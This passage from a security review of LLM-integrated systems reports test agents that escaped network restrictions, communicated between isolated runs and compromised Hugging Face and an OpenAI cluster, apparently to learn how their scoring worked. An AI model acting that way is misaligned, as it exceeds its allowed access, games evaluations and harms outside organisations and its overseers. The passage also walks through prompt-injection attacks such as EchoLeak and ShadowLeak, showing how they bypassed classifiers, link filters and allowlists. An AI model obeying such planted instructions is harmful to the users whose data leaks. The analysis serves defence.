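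The test also favours VIPER-MCP, because 67 of the 130 vulnerable servers had flaws that it had originally found. If it detected all of those again, its ten misses were among the other 63, and its miss rate on flaws found by others was about 16%, compared with the reported 7.7% for all 130.

### MCP servers on the open internet

Code in a public repository may never run, so Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, examined live servers. In July 2026 he confirmed 640 MCP servers on the internet and ran security tests on 414 of them. He checked the high-confidence findings by hand and reported 68 vulnerabilities. When he wrote, 19 were public, and he was withholding the other 49 to give maintainers time to fix them.

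He found that 91.8% of the tested servers didn't use OAuth, a common standard for authorising access. Some of these required an API key or another credential instead. In one of his scans, 106 of 464 servers (23%) offered tools without requiring any credentials.

How Padilla selected servers also affects the 91.8%. He excluded servers from the security tests if they answered his first connection with an authentication error, so the sample leaves out many of the better-protected ones. His results are evidence that many exposed servers exist, but they don't measure the share of all MCP servers that lack protection.

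Of the 464 servers in that scan, 193 had disappeared three days later. Some may have been experiments that their developers soon abandoned. These disappearances make it difficult to report flaws, since a researcher may be unable to confirm whether anybody fixed them. A company also can't assume that an outside server will stay available or keep the same code.

### Model files, packages and skills

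A model file can be dangerous before the model produces any output. Many developers have saved models in Python's pickle format, which stores instructions for rebuilding objects as well as data. Those instructions can call other functions, so a malicious file can run code as soon as a program loads it. Wang and colleagues describe such a flaw in Hugging Face's Transformers, a popular library for running models.

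Safer formats, such as safetensors, store the weights as plain arrays of numbers with names and shapes. They prevent this attack on the loading program, but they can't show whether the weights contain a backdoor. Other files that come with a model also need checking. One application ran malicious code hidden in a model's chat template, a file that specifies how to format messages for the model.

Software packages have long posed a similar risk. A maintainer can repair a mistake that makes a package vulnerable, but a malicious package does what its author intended, so a company that uses one has to remove it. The company may also have to replace any passwords or keys that the package could read.

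Agent skills are harder to inspect because they mix code with instructions in ordinary language. Singh and colleagues describe an attack that hides malicious logic in a skill's documentation, for example in a code sample, which the agent then copies and runs while working on its task. A scanner that inspects only the skill's executable files would miss this attack.

Maloyan and Namiot (2026), in *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants*, compare the extension systems of four coding assistants. They list only GitHub Copilot's as having both a marketplace review and a full sandbox. They list no review for Claude Code, Cursor or OpenAI Codex, and only a partial sandbox for Claude Code. Their comparison covers literature up to the end of 2025 and doesn't count malicious skills, so a company can't use it to estimate its chance of installing one. Xu and Chen (2026), in *Security Attack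 and Defense Strategies for Autonomous Agent Frameworks*, also name weak trust arrangements for skills, plugins and marketplaces as an open problem.

### Signatures, pinned versions and bills of materials

To sign a file, a publisher computes its hash and uses a private key to create a signature *s*. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that

$$\operatorname{Verify}\big(k_{\text{public}},\,H(f),\,s\big)=\text{true}$$

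where $H(f)$ is the hash of file *f*. A successful check shows that someone with the private key signed this exact file. It therefore protects a company from a file that an outsider has altered on a download site, provided that the company has the right public key and the publisher has kept the private one secret.

Verifying a signature does not involve checking what the file does when it runs. Anthropic could have signed the flawed versions of its Git server, and every signature would have been valid. A publisher can also sign a model without knowing that somebody poisoned its training data.

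Dependency pinning means specifying the exact version of each package, preferably with its hash, so that a new release can't enter the system without review. It protects against a package that turns malicious in a later version, but it also keeps old flaws in place. A company that pinned Anthropic's Git server to a version earlier than 2025.12.17 and never revisited the choice would still have the two flaws described above.

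Pinning works less well for an MCP server that someone else runs, because the operator can change the code at any time. The company can store a hash of each tool's description and ask for approval again if the description changes. Padilla's tests included a similar check that compared a server's list of tools at two times. Such a check would miss a change in a tool's behaviour that left its description intact.

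A software bill of materials lists a system's components and their versions. For an LLM-integrated system, it can also include models, datasets and skills. It is most useful when somebody announces a new vulnerability. Five of the 24 MCP flaws that He and colleagues collected were in software development kits, which other developers build into their own products. A company's assistant may contain a kit that the company never chose, and a complete list would let staff find it quickly. The list doesn't reveal unknown flaws, and staff still have to install the update.

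Singh and colleagues recommend cryptographic signing, integrity checks and records of where models came from, but they don't measure how many attacks these defenses would prevent. The case for these defenses is based mainly on how they work and on experience with other software.

### What the records leave out

Wang and colleagues studied popular open-source projects. Outsiders can't inspect the code of a closed service, and its provider may fix a flaw on its own servers without publishing a CVE record, since customers have no update to install. A closed product may therefore have few CVE records because it is well built or because its provider discloses less.

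Vulnerability records are also likely to omit flaws in a company's own code. If its developers wrote the software that connects the assistant to the warehouse system, outside researchers probably haven't examined it. The company would have to test that code itself, because a scanner of public packages wouldn't check it.

Model behaviour is the largest omission from vulnerability records. A CVE record normally identifies a flaw in particular versions of a product that the maintainer can repair. LlamaIndex, for example, received one because it ran a model's output without adequate checks. A model's general tendency to follow instructions in emails usually receives no CVE number, because it can't be traced to a single faulty line of code and no version fully fixes it. A company could therefore install every available security update and still have an assistant that sends contracts to strangers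 when an email tells it to.

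## What incidents in deployed systems show

Incident reports cover some failures that vulnerability records miss, because many describe a model that followed instructions in untrusted text while the software around it worked as intended. Most published cases are demonstrations. Researchers attack a product already on the market, report the flaw to the vendor, and usually publish once the vendor has fixed it. These demonstrations are stronger evidence than laboratory tests because the attacks have to get past the vendor's real defences, but they don't show that criminals have stolen anyone's data.

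Reviews sometimes blur the distinction between incidents and demonstrations. Kim and colleagues list access to private repositories on GitHub among "recent incidents", while Chang and colleagues describe what appears to be the same case as a demonstration. Kim and colleagues also write in their introduction that attackers are using web agents to get into people's bank accounts, but they give no victim, bank or date.

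### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

In January 2025, researchers at the security company Aim Security found a way to steal data from Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions from their email and files. The attacker only had to send the victim an email. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, draw on Aim's account to explain how the attack got past three defences:

1. The email reads like an ordinary business request to a colleague. Microsoft's prompt injection classifier is meant to catch commands aimed at Copilot, but it lets this one through.
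2. The employee later asks Copilot a question, and Copilot retrieves the email along with internal documents. Following the email's instructions, it puts the most sensitive details it can find into a web address in its answer.
3. Copilot's output filter removes links to outside sites, but it recognises only the most common way of writing them. The attacker's email asks for a less common notation, which the filter misses.
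4. The address is that of an image, so the chat window tries to load it at once, without a click.
5. The chat window may load images only from approved sites, which should block the attacker's server. But one approved site is a Microsoft Teams service that fetches previews of other web pages. The image address points to this service, which passes the stolen data to the attacker.

The email also told Copilot not to mention it. The employee would have seen at most a broken image.

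The attack entered at the data layer and got past a model-layer classifier, then two service-layer checks. One check relied on a list of link formats and the other on a list of trusted sites, and both lists were flawed. No rule stopped private data from going into a web address that came from a stranger's email. Information-flow control blocks this kind of flow.

Reddy and Gujral suggest that Microsoft could have blocked EchoLeak by putting tags around outside text and telling the model not to obey it. This seems too confident, because spotlighting also marks untrusted text and adaptive attacks got past it easily.

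Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, so customers had nothing to install, and it reported no known exploitation. According to Reddy and Gujral, Copilot now strips images and the less common kind of link from outside content, and companies can reportedly stop it from using outside emails in some contexts. The second change is more thorough, but a purchasing manager who turned it on could no longer ask Copilot to summarize a supplier's emails.

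Copilot had a similar flaw before EchoLeak. According to *Trust No AI* (2024), a phishing email could make Copilot search the victim's inbox and hide the results in a link as invisible characters. The victim had to click the link for the data to leak. The flaw was discovered in February 2024, and Microsoft fixed it that July. Another 2024 attack, on ChatGPT's Mac app, leaked conversations through an invisible image without a click. Both cases contradict Reddy and Gujral's claim that EchoLeak was the first known use of prompt injection to extract data from a production AI system.

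Another Copilot flaw followed in October 2025. STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-59252* (2025) lists it with the same severity score as EchoLeak and marks it as not exploited. The public description mentions command injection but doesn't give the steps of the attack, so outsiders can't tell whether it is a variation on EchoLeak.

### Why one leak scores 3.1 and another 9.3

Microsoft gave EchoLeak a CVSS score of 9.3 (critical) (Lutra Security, *CVE-2025-32711*, 2025). The US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) assessed it separately and scored it 7.5 (Aqua Security, *CVE-2025-32711*, 2025). Moia and colleagues give user data exfiltration, the closest threat in their catalogue, a score of 3.1 (low).

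All three scores come from the same version of the formula, so they differ because the analysts chose different values. The table starts with Moia and colleagues' values and changes one at a time.

| Change in assumption | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|
| None (Moia and colleagues' rating) | 3.1 | Low |
| The loss of confidential data is high, not low | 5.3 | Medium |
| The attack needs no action by a user | 5.9 | Medium |
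| The attack's complexity is low, not high (NVD's rating) | 7.5 | High |
| The damage spreads beyond the vulnerable component | 8.6 | High |
| The attack also does some damage to integrity (Microsoft's rating) | 9.3 | Critical |

The size of each step depends on the order of the changes, but the loss of data is clearly important. The catalogue entry covers plain chatbots as well as agents. A chatbot may hold little more than the current conversation, while Copilot could read any email or file that the victim could open.

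EchoLeak was hard to discover, but anyone with a working version could have sent the same email to many companies, which supports the low complexity rating that Microsoft and NVD gave it.

Their view of user interaction is more debatable. EchoLeak needed no click, but the employee still had to ask Copilot a question that led it to retrieve the email. If that counts as interaction, Microsoft's severity score falls to 8.2 and the rating falls to high.

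The remaining gap between NVD and Microsoft comes mainly from scope. Microsoft treated the damage as spreading beyond Copilot, and NVD did not.

A score of 3.1 may be right for an unspecified system, but a company whose assistant reads both strangers' emails and confidential files should assume a figure closer to Microsoft's.

Other published ratings of EchoLeak are harder to defend. Microsoft's record marks exploit code as "unproven", although Aim had a working attack months before the record appeared. Microsoft may have meant that no code was public. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry in a European vulnerability database, includes an automated forecast from November 2026. It gives a 7.2% chance that attackers will exploit EchoLeak within 30 days, higher than the forecast for 94% of vulnerabilities. Microsoft had fixed the flaw for every customer 18 months before that forecast. Such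 forecasts are useful for software that customers may have forgotten to update, but make little sense for a service the vendor has already repaired.

### Other demonstrations on live products

The GitHub case began with a public issue, a post in which anyone can report a problem with a project's code. Chang and colleagues explain that the attacker's issue looked genuine, so a user asked an agent to deal with it. The agent, which was connected to GitHub through MCP, followed instructions in the issue, read the user's private repositories and published what it found in a proposed change to the public project.

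Every step of the attack used a tool and a permission that the user had given the agent, so fixing the code in the GitHub connection wouldn't remove the problem. A credential that worked only for the public repository would have prevented the leak, however persuasive the instructions in the GitHub issue were. But users who work on several projects would then have to manage several credentials.

ShadowLeak was an attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent that targeted users who had connected it to Gmail. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes an email with visually hidden instructions for the agent to find sensitive data in the inbox and visit a web address that included the data. Researchers reported the flaw in June 2025, and a fix followed in early August. There is no evidence that anyone used the attack against the public.

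In EchoLeak, the victim's chat window made the request that leaked the data. In ShadowLeak, the provider's servers made the request, so it might not have appeared in the victim's browser or in the employer's monitoring of its computers. Because this traffic never crosses the employer's network, the employer can't block it and has to either rely on the provider to restrict the agent or not connect the mailbox.

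Chang and colleagues describe an attack on Devin, a coding agent, that was split between two web pages. The first page made Devin start a web server that exposed its files locally, then sent Devin to the second page, which made it open the server to the internet and leak the address. A filter that checked each page separately might have classified both as no worse than odd technical advice, but a rule against opening the agent's machine to the internet would have stopped the attack at the second step.

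Some attacks work without a tool call. In another of Chang and colleagues' cases, an attacker hid an instruction in one cell of a spreadsheet. When a user asked a command-line assistant about a customer, the assistant added control characters to its answer that encoded data from other rows. The Mac's Terminal program interpreted those characters and looked up an internet address that contained the data.

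EchoLeak, the earlier Copilot attack and this one all leaked data through the way the assistant displayed its output. Such leaks can be simple to fix. *Trust No AI* reports that Amazon closed a similar one in its Q assistant for businesses by no longer turning web addresses into clickable links. This is less convenient for users, but the filter no longer has to recognise every way of writing a link.

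### Harm that begins without an outside attacker

In March 2023, a bug in an open-source library caused ChatGPT to expose some users' data to other users, without any attack on the system or manipulation of the model. Moia and colleagues list names, email addresses, payment addresses and credit card details among the exposed data. OpenAI confirmed the leak, took the service offline and had the bug fixed.

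In 2026, AI developers' own agents broke into outside systems during tests. OpenAI's agents, running with some of the model's safeguards switched off, got past their network restrictions through a shared package service. They also used the service to communicate between runs that should have been isolated, according to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*. The agents compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, which hosts the best-known public repository of models, and gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. No outside attacker was directing them. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in August 2026 that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, apparently to learn how the test's scoring worked. Anthropic also disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu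 Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026).

The table compares the main cases by where they began and which control was missing.

| Case | Where it began | Known victims | Control that failed or was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Data layer: an email | None reported | Injection classifier, link filter and list of approved sites |
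| GitHub connection | Data layer: a public issue | None reported | Credentials limited to one repository |
| ShadowLeak | Data layer: an email | None reported | Limits on where the agent could send private data |
| Devin | Data layer: two web pages | None reported | Limits on opening the agent's machine to the internet |
| ChatGPT leak | Service layer: a bug in a library | ChatGPT users | A check that each record belonged to the user who received it |
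| OpenAI's agents | Model layer: the agents' own choices | Hugging Face, OpenAI | Complete control over the package service's outside requests |

The last case is difficult to place in the reviews' classification schemes, which assume a human attacker. Truong-Le and colleagues include only sources that report an attack, exclude ordinary model errors, and record the attacker's access and objective for each attack. Their search ended in July 2026, the month of the incident, so timing alone may explain why the incident is missing. But it would still have been hard to classify. Their class for computer-use and coding agents fits the means, and their multi-agent class fits the communication between runs. Their class for manipulated goals doesn't fit, because the agents were pursuing the tasks OpenAI had set and nobody had changed their goals.

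Moia and colleagues' insider category comes closer, because it doesn't require malice. They define insiders as employees and partners, but they could extend the definition to an agent with privileged access. This would also point to suitable controls, since companies already limit what one employee can do alone and keep records of what employees do. The ChatGPT leak, which they mention in their introduction, is hard to classify for a different reason. Their entry for flawed software dependencies assumes that someone exploits the flaw.

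None of the three types of adversary that Kim and colleagues define is an agent acting on its own. Their separate list of risks includes an agent acting on its own mistakes, so their scheme can describe the damage but has no category for its source. The OWASP list for agentic applications handles this case better because it has an entry for rogue agents.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* avoids the difficulty by classifying forbidden actions instead of attackers. Its case studies involve outside adversaries, but it applies the same security requirements whether the cause is an attacker, an error or a misaligned objective. It also allows for the model attacking the controls. If the package service had been unable to make arbitrary requests, no agent, hijacked or self-directed, could have used it to reach the internet.

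The cause of an incident still matters when a company chooses other mitigations. Screening emails and web pages can block an outsider's instructions, but it does not stop an agent from using forbidden means to complete its assigned task, because there is no malicious text to find.

### The limits of case reports

In this selection, every case with known victims began without an outside attacker. Some outside attacks may be missing, because a thief who steals contracts through an assistant has good reason to hide it and the victim may never notice. The selection therefore doesn't show that outsiders are the smaller danger.

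Researchers also usually delay publication until a fix is ready. This protects customers, but it can leave users unaware for months that a product is vulnerable. The delay was about four months for EchoLeak and five for the Copilot flaw of 2024. The public record is limited to flaws that someone found and chose to report, and it probably leans towards famous products, where a discovery attracts more attention.

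Vendors' statements about exploitation are difficult to check. Microsoft may be right that nobody used EchoLeak, but only Microsoft can search the relevant logs, and the attack was designed to look like normal use. Suppose that a search of the logs has a 10% chance of detecting any one theft, independently of the others. The chance of missing all of ten thefts would be

$$0.9^{10}\approx 35\%$$

A report of "no known exploitation" is reassuring only if the vendor also explains what it searched for and how likely the search was to find it.

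Several publications about the same case also add less confirmation than they seem to. Reddy and Gujral rely heavily on the account from Aim, a security company with an interest in publicity. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists the same severity score as Microsoft, 9.3, and probably copies it. NVD's score is a separate judgement of severity, not a second test of the attack. The Hugging Face case is better supported because the victim, the developer and outside investigators all published accounts.

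None of these reports gives the rate at which attacks occur or succeed. Reddy and Gujral note that over 10,000 businesses were using Copilot by mid-2024, but nobody outside Microsoft knows how many received a malicious email or how often Copilot followed the instructions in one. The small number of recorded incidents could mean that the defences work, as OWASP suggests, that few criminals have tried, or that victims haven't noticed. A company can measure its own exposure by counting how many outside emails its assistant reads and how often the assistant then tries to contact an address that appeared only in one of them.
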